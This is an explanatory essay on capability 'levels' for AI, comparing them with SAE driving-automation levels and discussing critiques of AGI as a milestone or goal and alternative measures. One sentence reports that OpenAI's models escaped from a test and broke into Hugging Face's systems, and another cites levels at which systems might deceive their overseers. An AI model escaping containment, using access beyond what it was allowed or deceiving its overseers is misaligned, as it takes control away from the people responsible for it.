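Confusion about levels can be dangerous. In October 2025 a car using a driver-assistance system hit a stalled truck in China and killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and investigators blamed distraction and too much trust in the system. Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018) makes the stronger claim that the levels themselves encouraged an attitude that played a small part in several Tesla deaths. That is hard to establish, since the name "Autopilot" could have led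 drivers to trust the cars just as much.

#### What the levels achieved

In Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), the chair of SAE's committee defended the levels as a convention that could have been different but is at least complete and consistent, and said that without it people could not have their arguments about it. A ten-year review, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), also credits the levels with giving engineers a common terminology.

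Governments have used that terminology too. The US Department of Transportation adopted the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles (Heavy Duty Trucking). In August 2026 China released mandatory safety requirements for autonomous driving (China Daily, *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). The standard for Level 2 takes effect in January 2027, and the one for Levels 3 and 4 in July. Carmakers will bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4, and labels such as "L2.9" will lose their marketing power, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

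The use of driving automation levels in law is good evidence that a common vocabulary helps policy, but only part of it carries over to AI. "Level 3" is useful in a law because the step from Level 2 changes who has to watch the road and who may have to pay after a crash. An AI system's step from the 90th to the 99th percentile of performance doesn't change anyone's duties. Google DeepMind's autonomy scale is a closer match for the driving levels, since it also describes how people and machines divide a task. Driving also has a single set of levels that carmakers and governments recognize, whereas "Level 4" in AI has at least two meanings.

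### AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection goes beyond the design of any one ladder. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and the weapon affected the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not change what businesses or governments do.

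Part of their argument is about definitions. If AGI means outperforming people at most valuable work, whether a system qualifies depends on the world as well as the system. An AI can't replace a medical researcher, for example, if society does not let it run large experiments on people. If AGI means thinking as people do, outsiders have no good way to check. If it means high scores on benchmarks, companies can build systems that score well but are not much use elsewhere.

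They also argue that AI affects the economy only as organizations adopt it, which took decades for electricity and computers. When discussing risks, they distinguish capability (solving given tasks correctly) from power (the ability to change the world). Proving a theorem takes only capability. People decide how much power to give a system, such as whether it can order laboratory materials.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" changed no contract or safeguard, which supports the view that announcing AGI is not a milestone. The model's Critical rating in cybersecurity did change how OpenAI developed and released it, so a threshold for a particular dangerous ability can be a milestone even if AGI is not.

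Their argument about risk is also weakest on cybersecurity. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital before the rest of the economy adopts it. And people do not always decide how much power a system has, as OpenAI found when its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The argument about slow adoption is much more convincing for jobs and growth.

Morris and colleagues agree that a single endpoint is a poor guide, and instead offer levels, which can carry different risks. They associate "Expert AGI" with job losses, and "Virtuoso AGI" and above with systems that might deceive the people in charge of them. A graded scale works better here than a yes-or-no threshold, because a government can prepare for job losses without first settling whether AGI has arrived. But each level needs its own test, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about adoption applies to every level,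 since a system that performs at the 90th percentile in a laboratory doesn't replace workers until employers use it.

### AGI as a goal

Another objection is that talk of AGI distorts researchers' goals. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that such talk makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, where people believe they share a goal because they use the same word. Another is "generality debt", where developers rely on a system's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. The other four are that vague goals lead to bad experiments, that incentives or luck can decide which goals win, that people mistake choices about values for technical ones, and that the field excludes people and disciplines with relevant knowledge.

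Some researchers recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and giving the people AI affects more say. For example, a hospital might want to detect sepsis earlier with few false alarms. Researchers can test whether a system does that, and patients and nurses can say whether it is worth having.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that better definitions would solve these problems, and give Google DeepMind's levels as an example. They grant that the levels arguably reduce two of the traps, because Morris and colleagues separate the disagreements about AGI and could link each level to specific risks. They still reject the objection, mainly because a single unifying goal leaves less room for other goals, and because the term AGI now attracts hype however carefully someone defines it.

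One can accept most of this and still use a ladder, since measuring something does not oblige anyone to pursue it. Carmakers' retreat from Level 3 shows that companies can decline to move up a level when customers don't want it. The danger is greater if investors or governments reward companies simply for reaching a higher level, because AI companies would then have a reason to pursue Level 4 even where a better Level 2 product would do more good.

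### Levels without a fixed set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies four things: the set of possible tasks, how often each occurs, how to score performance, and the resources the system may use. The generality of a system *A* with a budget *B* is then its average score over the tasks:

*G*(*A*; *B*) = E[Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*)]

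Here Π is the score on a task *τ*, and E is the average over tasks, weighted by the task frequencies specified in the claim. If the tasks change, so does *G*, even if the system stays the same.

Majumdar proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer qualify as AGI. Suppose a system must average 90% to qualify, and it scores 99% on ordinary tasks and 20% on tasks that require learning something new. It passes with an average of 90.3% if 11 of every 100 tasks require new learning, but fails with 89.5% if 12 do.

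The verdict changed even though the score moved by less than one point. Replacing one task in 100 can move such an average by at most one point, so it matters only for systems close to the threshold. Slightly rewording all the tasks could lower the score much more if the system had learned to handle only the original wording. Evaluators should test for that and publish the score along with the verdict.

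Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This rules out a perfect certificate, but evaluators can still test a particular system on a sample of tasks and report the uncertainty, which is also how doctors learn whether a drug works.

The argument is best read as a list of what a claim about a level should include: the tasks, their frequencies, a standard of performance and a budget. A ladder can include all four. Google DeepMind's has only the standard of performance, and OpenAI's published wording has none of them.

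### Ladders and investors

Companies also have a financial interest in where they appear on their own ladders. Quartz noted in 2024 that OpenAI reportedly planned to share its levels with investors. Goldman thought being close to Level 2 was convenient for OpenAI because it showed the company was keeping up without suggesting anything alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI companies have a strong reason to declare AGI, since their valuations may partly depend on promises of it.

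None of this shows that OpenAI's levels are wrong. Companies tell investors many true things, and in 2024 OpenAI made only the modest claim that it was at Level 1. But a common vocabulary helps the public most when someone other than the seller defines the terms. OpenAI's levels have no tests, so the company cannot fail them, whereas a carmaker that sells a Level 3 system in China from July 2027 will have to meet a standard that the government wrote.

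### Choosing a measure

Three alternatives avoid some of these problems: a capability profile, a continuous measure such as METR's time horizon, and a count of the tasks that AI has automated. The table shows how each can help with three kinds of decision.

| Measure | Regulator | Buyer | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Which rules apply, if the law attaches duties to levels | The rough class of product | Whether a system has passed a threshold |
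| Capability profile | Which dangerous abilities are high | Strengths and gaps to compare with a job | Which abilities are falling behind |
| Continuous measure | How close a system is to a limit | What length of task to try, if the work resembles the test | The rate of improvement |
| Count of automated tasks | Which jobs are changing | How much of a job the system could take over | The pace of automation, if the list of tasks stays fixed |

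A buyer usually needs a profile of a system's abilities. Suppose an evaluator requires a system to reach the 99th percentile on 90% of tasks for Level 4, and two systems each do so on 92%. Both qualify, but one is weak at contract law and the other at translation, so a law firm should buy only the second. The profile should also describe the product as people will use it. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write instructions good enough to get its best pictures. They recommend that a model's documentation list its mixture of levels, which would give buyers a simple profile.

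A forecaster is better off with a continuous measure than with a ladder, since it can show progress between thresholds and does not jump when a system moves from 89.5% to 90.3%. But METR's time horizons differ greatly between software and other work, so a forecaster should track several measures rather than one.

Counts of automated tasks are closest to what employers and governments care about, but they are easy to misread. If AI can do 18 of the 20 tasks in a job, but the other two take up half the working day, AI saves at most half the labor. A job's tasks can also change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to work that AI can't yet do. If AI does ten of a job's 20 tasks and the worker then takes on five new ones, the automated share falls from 50% to 40%, even though AI is doing as much as before.

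Regulators need thresholds in order to act, and a few thresholds for particular abilities will usually serve them better than one general level. AI companies' own safety policies already work this way. A continuous measure can also show when a system is approaching a threshold, so that safeguards are ready in time.

A ladder is good enough when the person using it would make the same decision about any two systems on the same level. Driving levels meet this condition for some questions of liability, but not for choosing which car to buy. Google DeepMind's narrow levels meet it for choosing a strong Go opponent, where only one skill matters. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's ladders are both good enough for a rough description in a news article. OpenAI's Level 4 is too broad for setting a research laboratory's budget, because it covers both software that suggests useful molecules to a chemist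 and software that could do the chemist's research alone.
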